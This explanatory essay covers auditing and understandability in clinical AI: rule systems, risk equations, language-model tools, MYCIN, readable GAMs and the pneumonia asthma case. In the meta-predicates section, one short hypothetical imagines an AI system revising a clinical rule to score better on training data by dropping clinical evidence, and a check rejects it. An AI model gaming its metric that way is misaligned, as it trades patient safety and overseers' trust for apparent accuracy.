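# Understandability as an Auditing Requirement for Clinical AI

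## What it means to audit the logic of a clinical AI system

Clinical AI systems help health professionals diagnose patients and decide on their care. Most are clinical decision support, which is software that gives a professional information or recommendations about a particular patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact, a mark on an X-ray where a bone may be broken, or a draft treatment plan. Hospitals have used the simpler kinds for decades. In the past few years they have also started using language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply.

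Somebody has to check a clinical AI system before a hospital adopts it, look for the cause when it produces a strange recommendation, and decide whether it stays in use. Professional and public bodies also revise their clinical guidelines, which are dated sets of recommendations for care, so a recommendation that was correct in January may be out of date by March.

Researchers disagree about whether the people who audit a clinical AI system need to know how it gets from its inputs to its output. That path, the system's operational logic, consists of the inputs it uses, the rules or learned weights it applies to them, and the sources it relies on. Understandability is the degree to which a given person, such as an auditor or a clinician, can follow the operational logic well enough to check it. Some researchers want logic that a person can read. Others would judge a system by its test results,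 as doctors judge many drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. A third group puts most weight on records that let an investigator reconstruct what happened. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications with arguments on this question, found no consensus among them and no trend over time.

### Four kinds of system

The way a clinical AI system is built determines how much logic there is to see and who can see it. The oldest kind of system consists of hand-written rules. For example, the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens the effect of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, so a patient who takes both may bleed. A short rule can guard against this by showing a warning and suggesting another antibiotic when the medication list contains warfarin and the new prescription is for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.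 Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a fixed check like this as a safeguard, after a language model in one of their test cases recommended the antibiotic to a patient on warfarin. The rule's operational logic consists of its conditions, its drug lists and the reference work its author consulted. Anyone with access to the rule file can read all of this logic, though the prescriber usually sees only the warning.

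Published risk equations come next. QRISK, which British doctors use, estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The committee behind NICE's *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2015), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence that was last updated in February 2026, used a QRISK score below 10% to describe people at relatively low risk. Equations of this family usually take the form

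risk = 1 − S^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where each x is a fact about the patient (age, blood pressure, smoking) measured against a reference person, each b is the weight for that fact, and S is the share of reference people who stay free of the disease over the period. Once the weights are in print, anyone can recompute a patient's score. The equation alone does not show why a weight has the value it has. For that an auditor needs to know which patients the researchers studied, and when.

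Predictors trained on patient data also have weights, but far too many to print. The running example in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) is a program that detects hip fractures on X-rays. A training procedure adjusted its weights on labelled images, and its operational logic consists of those weights, the steps that prepare each image, and the threshold above which a score counts as a fracture. The developer can open the file of weights, but a hospital rarely can, because developers guard it as intellectual property. Opening the file also explains little. According to the review of the explainability debate, engineers can in principle describe the inner workings of any program completely, but the description may be too unwieldy for any human to follow.

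When a clinical AI system uses a language model, its logic is spread across several parts. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied a tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The clinician pressed a button and chose one of four prompts. Software then sent the prompt and de-identified data from the visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the model's advice appeared in a text box in the patient's record. The clinic can read the prompt and the data, but OpenAI holds the model's weights. Other tools add retrieval, in which software looks up documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model to answer from. Those documents are then part of the logic too.

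Physicians who reviewed 1,469 of these visits found fabricated or inaccurate content in 3.4% of them and harmful recommendations in 7.8%. Some faults can be traced to a particular part of the logic. The model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi lies at about 1,800 metres, where such a reading is unremarkable. A clinic could add both facts to its prompt without access to the model's weights.

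Real products mix these kinds, so an auditor has to examine each component separately. For example, a drug-interaction rule may screen a language model's drafts, and a trained predictor may feed a score into a set of rules.

### The vocabulary of explanation

Writers on clinical AI use its terms loosely. Transparency is the broadest. The US FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written with the Canadian and British regulators, defines it as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to the people concerned. That information covers intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic. Because of that qualification, a manufacturer can be fairly transparent about a device whose logic nobody can follow.

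An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read its whole calculation directly, like a short list of rules or a risk equation. Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022), in *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine*, define interpretability more psychologically, as how well a user can intuit the cause of a decision and predict the system's results. They reserve "understandability" for the user's ability to determine how the system works. The two don't always occur together, since a radiologist who has worked beside a tool for years may predict its output quite well and still have no idea how it works.

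For models that nobody can read, developers can supply a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output after the model is built. For an X-ray, this is typically a heat map that colours the regions that most influenced the result. The explanation may misdescribe the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies* adopts a strict 2021 definition by Markus and colleagues, under which an opaque system counts as explainable only if it comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful.

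Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, and a local explanation covers one output. For a risk equation, the table of weights is global, while a breakdown of one patient's score (so much from age, so much from smoking) is local. A heat map on one hip X-ray is also local, so an auditor cannot learn from it how the detector handles deformed hips in general. A committee deciding whether to buy the detector needs a global explanation, while a doctor seeing a patient mostly wants a local one.

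Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which inputs, sources, software version and steps led to an output. It does not require insight into the model's weights. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which covers language models that extract facts from medical records, gives an example in which the software stores the finding "3.2 cm mass in the left lung" with the exact position of those words in the radiology report, so that a clinician can check the source. In *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) treat explainability, understandability and traceability as separate demands. They found that the European Union has binding rules for explanations and traceability but only advisory texts on understandability.

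### Validation, debugging and governance

The word "audit" covers three jobs, which require different amounts of knowledge about the system's logic. One is validation, which establishes whether a system performs well enough for a stated use. Its most demanding common form is external validation, which tests the system on patients from different places or periods than those in the development data. A validator has to know what inputs the system takes, whom it is for and which patients its developers drew on, but does not need to know how it works internally.

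Debugging is the search for the cause of a wrong output. It requires the exact input, the system version, the component that went wrong and, if there is a trustworthy one, a local explanation. Governance means deciding whether to put a system into use, under what limits, and when to withdraw it. The people who govern a system seldom need its weights. They need its intended use, its known failure modes, the dates of its sources, notice of every change, and someone accountable for it. Mui and colleagues, for instance, want each review of an AI failure to end with a corrective action, a named owner and a timeline, under an authority independent of the developers and the vendor.

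Liu and colleagues complicate this division by defining algorithmic errors to include correct outputs that come from a plainly flawed process, because such a process is likely to fail later. Their example is a model meant to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays that had learned to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Its area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 among patients with drains, and 0.77 among patients without drains, who still needed a diagnosis. A validator who looked only at the overall score might well have passed the model. Comparing the two groups was enough to expose the fault, and that requires labels for the drains but no inspection of the model's weights.

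### The medical algorithmic audit, step by step

Liu and colleagues' framework is the most fully developed procedure for this kind of inquiry. It includes tasks for both developers, who can change the system, and users, who can only change how they use it. Liu and colleagues adapted it from Raji and colleagues' general scheme for auditing AI, and they illustrate all five stages of the framework with a hip fracture example.

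In the first stage, scoping, the auditors write down the system's intended use (finding fractures of the upper thigh bone, so that the patient goes to the orthopaedic team and has further scans if necessary) and its intended impact, such as earlier surgery and fewer needless scans. They also name any outcome so bad that it must never happen.

In the mapping stage, auditors chart the system's components, from the selection of images to the final output, and the clinical pathway around it. They then try to anticipate errors using failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. For each step, they ask what could go wrong and what would follow, and they rank the possible failures by severity, frequency and the chance that somebody notices in time. In the hip fracture audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury, nothing to be done) to 4 (injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most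 once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditors dropped the detection score because staff could not easily have spotted most of the errors in the existing workflow, which is itself rather worrying. The combined score ranks risks by urgency, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark.

Next the auditors collect documents and data: a description of the datasets, a summary of the model and its version, a data-flow diagram, earlier test results, and any heat maps. Liu and colleagues give access to the full training data a low priority, since errors on training data have little relation to errors in use. They take a similar view of the model's weights. They think a "white box" audit, with access to code and parameters, can be useful, but that a "black box" audit, in which the auditor can submit new cases and see the outputs, gives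 most of the same benefit.

Testing has three parts, one of which is exploratory error analysis. The auditors go through the false alarms and missed cases one by one and look for something they share. In this audit, they repeatedly found abnormal bones and joints among the errors. They then labelled every such hip in the dataset and found an error rate of 50% in that group, compared with 2.5% overall.

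Auditors use subgroup testing to look for such weak spots deliberately. Some subgroups are the usual ones, defined by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital. An eye-disease detector that Ting and colleagues tested on ten outside datasets had a specificity (the share of healthy eyes it correctly cleared) that ranged from 73.3% to 92.2%. Other subgroups come from knowledge of the task, such as patients with chest drains, and someone often has to label them by hand. Because subgroups are small and an auditor may examine dozens, some differences will appear by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a bad result as a lead to confirm in a larger sample.

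Adversarial testing means deliberately changing the input to see how the output changes. Researchers who tested a detector of COVID-19 on chest X-rays this way found that the position of the shoulders and the letters marking left and right could mislead it. Part of this work is now automated. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025), a language model collects information about a site's imaging devices, image compression, lighting and patients, selects from 22 clinically motivated distortions, and starts a test of the image model on a tenth of the dataset. A complete audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop, so it can be repeated after every update, but it covers only the differences that somebody thought to simulate.

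In the last stage, reflection, developers and hospitals decide how to respond to the findings. A developer may retrain the model or change its threshold. A hospital may add human checks, restrict use or withdraw the tool, and it can agree in advance on a performance level below which it will withdraw the tool immediately. For the hip detector, the proposal was to keep monitoring its performance on deformed hips and to exclude them from the intended use if the failure was confirmed.

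*The medical algorithmic audit* is a viewpoint article, and one of its authors carried out its main worked audit. The article acknowledges that this type of failure analysis has known problems of reproducibility and completeness. It also leaves open who should carry out the audits, since few people have both the clinical and the computing skills. Most of its examples involve images, where the right answer, such as whether a hip is broken, does not depend on published guidelines. The right treatment recommendation, however, can change with the guidelines while the software stays the same.

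### An unexpected recommendation

Suppose a general practitioner in England sees a patient with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and, as far as the doctor knows, no other relevant illness. The decision support system recommends slow-release metformin and an SGLT-2 inhibitor, a drug that helps the kidneys remove excess sugar. The doctor expected metformin alone. At least six things could explain the disagreement.

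| Possible cause | How it could arise here | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The system used an old kidney result. Today's filtration rate is 25, too low for metformin | The values the system received, with dates and patient identity, set against the record |
| Patient outside the intended use | The patient is 17, or really has type 1 diabetes | The statement of intended use, and a second look at the diagnosis |
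| Model fault | The record shows an earlier episode of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and the output takes no account of it | The same case run again with and without the episode; the rule that fired, or a faithful local explanation |
| Model behind current guidance | This would produce the reverse disagreement: the system proposes metformin alone and the doctor expects both drugs | The date and version of the guideline behind the rules, the prompt or the retrieved documents |
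| Clinician behind current guidance | The doctor learned the older first treatment | The current guideline, with its date |
| Sound but unfamiliar finding | The record contains signs of heart failure that the doctor has missed | Further tests on the patient; the system's past results in similar patients |

On these facts, the doctor is probably behind the current guidance. On 18 February 2026 NICE announced, in *Major changes to type 2 diabetes treatment could save thousands of lives*, that most people should now start on both metformin and an SGLT-2 inhibitor. Until then, most had started on metformin alone. Diabetes on the Net reports that the 2022 version had already recommended early SGLT-2 inhibitors for higher-risk groups, including people with heart failure. Doctors were slow to follow even that version, and NICE's committee found the drugs under-prescribed throughout the UK.

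Doctors' memory of guidelines is unreliable in other fields too. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Models and Human Experts in Managing Dyslipidemia*, a test on treating abnormal blood fats, specialists answered 50% of questions in line with the guideline, residents 21 to 32%, and AI models 91%. The comparison favors the models, because the doctors had no reference works and the guideline may have been in the models' training data. Still, the result suggests that an auditor should not treat the clinician's surprise as evidence against the system.

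Matching the guideline does not show that a system's logic is sound either. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a language model's advice on breathing support in 20 cases. They agreed with only 65% of the recommendations, although 95% fitted the guidelines. In six cases they found that clinically important information was missing, and in three the explanation contained incorrect content. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer team meetings, describes a recurrent problem in which the advice follows the guideline perfectly but ignores a reason why the patient cannot have the treatment. In the diabetes case, the ketoacidosis row of the table is the main concern, because NICE tells clinicians to check for that risk before they start an SGLT-2 inhibitor, and a system can apply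 the headline recommendation correctly but skip the check.

Clinicians' own checks cover only part of the table. Cardiologists in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* mostly responded to a contradictory AI result by ordering more investigations, asking a colleague or reviewing the patient's wider data. Those steps may well catch a wrong input or confirm an unfamiliar finding, but they don't show which version of the software ran or which edition of a guideline it used. That requires records, and Mui and colleagues list what an investigator would want: the input and output, the model version and configuration, the approved use alongside the actual use, the origin and completeness of the source data, and the logs.

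Causes can also combine. In one test case, a patient asks to refill methotrexate, an arthritis drug normally taken once a week, at the daily dose printed on her pill bottle. The outside records give no schedule. The language model recommended the daily refill, which could kill her. The input was wrong and the model did not flag the error, so correcting the record would fix only the first fault. Two reviewers classified this case and four others by trigger, mechanism, effect on care and remedy, and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence for the scheme because the reviewers were two of its authors and the cases were illustrations rather than clinical incidents.

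Some disagreements involve no fault. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* separates technical failures, such as a result attached to the wrong patient, from cases where a clinician sees the intended result and reasonably chooses otherwise, and concludes that a count of overrides cannot by itself identify error. A sound but unfamiliar finding is the hardest cause to establish, because an investigator tends to reach that explanation by ruling out the others. Sometimes the record settles the question quickly. In Nairobi, a clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman, and the model's advice pointed to blood counts that suggested iron deficiency. The clinician could check the counts, and added the anaemia to the notes.

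A trained predictor that rates a patient as high-risk may have no such figure to look up. Rerunning the case helps only if the same version is still available, and vendors often replace models without keeping the old one accessible to hospitals. Mui and colleagues propose that the reviewers record a missing log or an unknown version as a weakness that needs correcting, even when the patient came to no harm.

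## The case for systems whose logic can be read

A surprising recommendation is easiest to investigate when the system can display the rule or weight that produced it. Researchers built clinical systems with this ability in the 1970s, and the argument for readable logic has changed little since. An auditor who can read the logic can find a fault and often repair it without rebuilding the rest of the system.

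### MYCIN and TEIRESIAS

MYCIN was a Stanford University program for advising doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of hundreds of if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of its conclusion. For example, under Rule 9, a round organism with a negative Gram stain (a standard laboratory test) is probably *Neisseria*, with a strength of 0.8, where 1 is certainty. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, worked backwards from a question such as "which organism is this?" to the rules that could answer it, and then to the facts those rules required. It prompted the doctor for any fact it could not derive.

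MYCIN kept a record of these steps, so the doctor could interrupt and question it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session in *Methods for Generating Explanations* in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays Rule 37. The organism is already known to be a gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen. If the infection began outside hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brings up Rule 3, which uses the family to identify the organism. The HOW command shows how a finding was reached. It traces the finding about oxygen to Rule 27 and the stain result to the doctor's answer to question 11. A user could therefore tell a mistaken rule from a mistaken input, which are separate causes in the diabetes example above.

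Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes a companion program, TEIRESIAS, through which a medical expert with no programming skills could repair the rules. One session went as follows:

1. MYCIN attributes a bloodstream infection to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejects *Pseudomonas* and adds that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and certain *Proteus* species are missing.
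2. TEIRESIAS displays the rule behind *Pseudomonas*, Rule 184, which gives weak evidence (0.3) for it when the organism's family is unknown. The expert accepts the rule but replies that MYCIN should have known the family, Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS lists the two rules that might have established that family and marks the condition that blocked each. Rule 50, for example, covers only infections caught in hospital. The expert considers both rules correct and agrees that neither should have applied, so a rule must be missing.
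4. The expert types a new rule in English. If the patient has a primary bloodstream infection and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS compares this with the existing rules and points out that similar ones usually mention where the organism entered the body. The expert adds the digestive tract.
5. TEIRESIAS stores the rule with its author, date, patient and reason, then reruns the case. *Pseudomonas* disappears. The two missing organisms appear, because another rule can now use the family to suggest them.

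Davis created this fault by deleting a rule from MYCIN, and he also played the expert. The session therefore shows that such a repair is possible, but not how often practising doctors could manage one. TEIRESIAS also assumed that the inference engine was sound and that the expert understood roughly how it worked. Even so, few modern systems offer anything as good for debugging. The expert had to judge only one rule at a time, and one new rule corrected all three errors.

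### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, later tried to use its rules to teach medical students and found that they explained surprisingly little. His paper *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN contained none of this reasoning. A doctor treating a seven-year-old with a dangerous infection might well accept stained teeth in order to cure it, but nothing in the rule shows that this is the choice. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he had already written an essay in April 1975 on why the tetracycline rule was so hard to understand.

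Other parts of MYCIN's logic were visible but easy to misread. One rule applied to alcoholic patients over 17. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the age limit to keep the program from asking whether they were. A reader could mistake that limit for a medical finding. The order of MYCIN's questions often reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules, but it looked like a diagnostic strategy.

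Clancey found that doctors often could not justify the rules they followed, or did so only slowly and tentatively. Someone therefore has to work out the justification and record it separately. TEIRESIAS prompted for a reason, but in the session above Davis typed that the system had failed to deduce the organism's family. That describes the software fault and gives no medical grounds for the new rule. An auditor reading the rule decades later can see exactly what it does but cannot tell whether the medical knowledge behind it has changed.

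### One curve per input

Hand-written rules contain only what experts thought to include. For predictions learned from patient data, the leading readable alternative is the generalized additive model (GAM), which has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the probability of the outcome, such as death, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each x is one input, such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve that converts that input into points for or against the outcome. Logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A GAM's curves can bend, so the risk from age can stay flat until 50 and then climb.

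The points are added together, so an auditor can examine the age curve without knowing anything else about the patient. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the breakdown of a patient's score is exact, because it is the calculation itself. Some GAMs add terms for pairs of inputs, f(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a person can view as a heat map. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) from Microsoft Research is a widely used version. *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* describes a recent application in Aboriginal perinatal mental health, where the team chose an EBM partly because clinicians hesitate to use predictions they cannot follow.

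### The asthma term

The best-known argument for models whose logic can be read comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that learned readable rules from one of the datasets produced the strange rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

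The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have denied patients with asthma the care that kept their death rate low. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they chose logistic regression instead because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

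In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each. They trained a GAM with ten added pair terms, and the asthma effect reappeared, this time as one of 56 graphs. An auditor who opens that graph sees the score drop when asthma changes from "no" to "yes".

In the illustrative calculation below, the baseline and the points for age 86 come from the article, but the other values are invented. Suppose a hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk of death exceeds 20%.

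| | As learned | Asthma term removed | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| All other terms | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total log-odds | −1.647 | −1.247 | −0.847 |
| Predicted risk, 1 / (1 + e^−total) | 16.2% | 22.3% | 30.0% |
| Decision | Home | Admit | Admit |

With the original term, the hospital sends this patient home. Setting the term to zero reverses the decision without changing any other curve. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions overall. Redrawing the curve is harder to justify, because nearly all the asthma patients received intensive care and the data cannot show how dangerous pneumonia would have been for them without it. The +0.40 would have to come from a doctor's judgement.

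An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the fault, because the test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients and had received the same care. A model that treated asthma as protective would therefore have predicted their outcomes well. In a talk on the case, Caruana (2017) argued that high accuracy on test data is not enough, and that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it on patients. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, written by infectious disease specialists, similarly argues that an implausible association in a readable model can alert clinicians to bias or errors in the data.

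The new model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had missed both patterns.

The researchers found the asthma problem by training a readable model on the same kind of data as the opaque one. A hospital could do that as a check on the data and still deploy the opaque model, so the story supports a slightly weaker conclusion than people often draw from it. The hospital would then know about faults that both models were likely to share, but not about any that only the opaque model had.

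### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it could replace the model. Because it does not, it must be wrong in some cases, and a user cannot tell whether the case at hand is one of them. Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much. For example, a heat map of where a network found evidence for a husky in a picture can look almost the same as its heat map for a flute in that picture.

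Rudin also argues that people often have information that a model lacks, and that they cannot judge how far to adjust an opaque score to account for it. For example, COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A doctor who has just learned something that is missing from the patient's record has the same problem with an opaque score. Another of Rudin's objections is that complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

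The case for interpretable models depends partly on whether opaque ones are much more accurate. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth, at least for data with meaningful inputs. On records from Broward County, Florida, three short rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. With limited data, many different models come close to the best achievable accuracy, and if this group is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. That makes a good interpretable model likely in many fields but doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset, and Rudin concedes that finding one may be computationally hard.

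Readable models can end up more accurate than opaque ones. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the results, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

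### What readability costs in accuracy

Choosing a readable model for tables of patient data usually sacrifices little accuracy, but the loss is not always zero. In the 2015 pneumonia study, the readable model, a GAM with pair terms, had the highest AUC at 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees (a method that adds up many small decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison left out the neural networks of the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression on the same data by about 0.02, so the networks may have been marginally better than the GAM. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model and the boosted trees both had an AUC of 0.783.

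More recent results are mixed. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for its best opaque model and 0.900 for a GAM, and treats the difference as a real loss in performance. Given a thousand pairs of cases, each with one case that has the outcome and one that does not, the opaque model would rank about 17 more pairs correctly. That improvement could be worth having in a screening programme for a million people but would be hard to notice in a single clinic.

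In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), boosted trees also outperformed a readable score at assessing hospital patients' risk of falling, but they were more sensitive to where the researchers drew the line between risk groups. The largest gap appears in *Clinical and radiographic factors associated with surgical approach selection*, a preliminary study of hip replacement. Its random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a cross-validated AUC of 0.956, against 0.920 for logistic regression. This is weak evidence, because the gap is about one standard deviation and the scores on the separate test set are consistent with a set of only 20 patients.

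Developers sometimes choose an opaque model even when they gain little from it. *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* describes LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, as comparable to boosted trees, which reached an AUC of 0.871 on new patients. The team still deployed the trees, partly because they handle missing values better and partly because a post-hoc method could explain them. A combination of several models had scored higher than either, at 0.888, so the team had already given up some accuracy for practical reasons, but it was not willing to do the same for readability.

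*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) treats explainable boosting machines as equal in accuracy to the leading opaque methods on tabular data, while *Explainability in action* notes that comparative studies in healthcare most often report tree ensembles as the best performers. Both can be right if the ensembles usually win by a narrow margin. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that GAMs compete well on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but fall behind when the outcome depends on several inputs acting together. A model limited to single inputs and pairs cannot represent a danger that arises only when, say, old age, kidney failure and a particular drug coincide.

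Performance also depends on which readable method is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, usually did best at predicting quantities. For predicting categories, which includes most diagnosis, the methods had no stable ranking. A developer who finds that one readable method performs worse than an opaque model has therefore not shown that other readable methods would too.

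On this evidence, Rudin is right that no trade-off is inevitable for tabular data. The milder proposal looks easy to defend, because a hospital could see what it would give up before deciding. In *Beyond Explainability*, an ethics essay from Santa Clara University, Hackstadt suggests that hospitals should have access to both kinds of model where accuracy differs, and ranks rigorous validation above readability.

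GAMs are harder to apply to images and text, because they need inputs that mean the same thing for every patient. Age meets this requirement, but a pixel's brightness doesn't, because the same pixel may fall on bone in one X-ray and on background in the next. In 2018 Rudin proposed a neural network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples. It classifies a bird as a sparrow, for example, because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But an auditor learns much less from "this patch resembles that patch" than from a curve with labelled axes, because the network doesn't specify how the patches are alike. All the recent comparisons described above used tabular data, so they don't support the claim that readable models can match opaque ones on X-rays or clinical notes.

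The pneumonia data show how the problem can go unnoticed. The model's inputs included chest X-ray findings, such as a collapsed lung, but only as finished entries in a table, and the model was readable from that point on. If an opaque network had supplied those entries, an auditor could have seen how much a collapsed lung added to the risk, but not why the network had classified the lung as collapsed.

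### Checking the evidence behind a rule

Readable logic also lets a computer do part of the audit. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a rule before anyone uses it. The method uses a domain-specific language, which is a small programming language for one kind of task. This one is for sorting genetic variants, the places where a patient's DNA differs from a reference, to find those likely to cause disease.

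One rule discards any variant with a frequency above 1% in a large population database, because a variant that common is unlikely to cause a rare disease. The rule's author uses labels, called meta-predicates, to specify what kind of data the rule should use. In this case, the data should be evidence (rather than, say, a measure of data quality), come from population genetics, and concern a single variant. A dictionary classifies more than 100 types of data in the same terms. When the software loads the rule, it compares the labels with the dictionary's classification of the data in the rule. The rule passes if every label matches at least one item of that data.

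A second rule is labeled as covering human genetics and a single variant, but it tests a score for how poorly a whole gene tolerates damage. The software rejects the rule because neither label fits the score. Bouzinier and colleagues also imagine an AI system that revises a rule to improve its accuracy on training data. The system removes a record that clinicians have linked a variant to disease and instead uses a computer's prediction that the variant is harmful. The new rule may well be more accurate on that data, but it fails the check because it no longer rests on clinical evidence. Such checks will matter more if language models start to draft clinical rules, as *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) proposes.

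The language also makes each decision traceable, because the rules run in a fixed order and the first one that applies decides the outcome. In a demonstration on 5,628,753 variants, the rules selected 55, and the software could show which rule had decided the outcome for each variant.

The check does not test whether 1% is the right threshold. One suitable item of data satisfies a label, so the check can miss an unsuitable item in the same rule. People have to assign the classifications by hand, which is evidently difficult, since the article itself classes the population frequencies as experimental evidence in one place and statistical evidence in another. The labels also have no field for a guideline's date, so a rule based on superseded guidance would pass the check. Bouzinier and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and have not yet tested whether it reduces errors or speeds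 up audits.

### Readable models that are hard to read

A model can have a simple form and still be too big to follow. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues has 4,456 terms, and an auditor who spent one minute on each term's graph would need more than 74 hours. They sort the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk, since usually fewer than a hundred matter for any one patient. This works well for debugging a single prediction, but it is less useful to a committee that has to approve the whole model, because a dangerous term may affect only patients whom nobody has looked at.

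Overlapping inputs also make auditing harder. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top four terms were the number of hospital stays ever (0.31 points), in the past twelve months (0.30), in the past six (0.28) and in the past three (0.21). The four counts include largely the same stays, so removing one term would leave most of the effect in place. Retraining without that input would change the other curves.

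Reading a curve correctly also takes medical knowledge. The asthma term stood out because any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia. A false pattern that looked plausible would attract no attention. An expert who removes whatever looks odd may also delete a true finding. In the pneumonia model, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest adults, which seems strange, but many of them may have had cancer since childhood. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another readable method, warns that its learned rules may reflect bias or measurement artefacts, and that users should not treat them as diagnostic thresholds until experts in the field have validated them.

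Sometimes the label on a graph is misleading. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120, so the curve had no data behind it anywhere in the normal range. If a hospital connected this model to a bedside monitor, the model would receive real readings of 70 or 80 and score most patients using that unsupported part of the curve.

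## The case for judging systems by tested results

A hospital could find the fault in that heart-rate curve without reading it, by comparing the model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes. Some researchers think such comparisons should decide whether a clinical AI system is used, even if nobody can follow its logic.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

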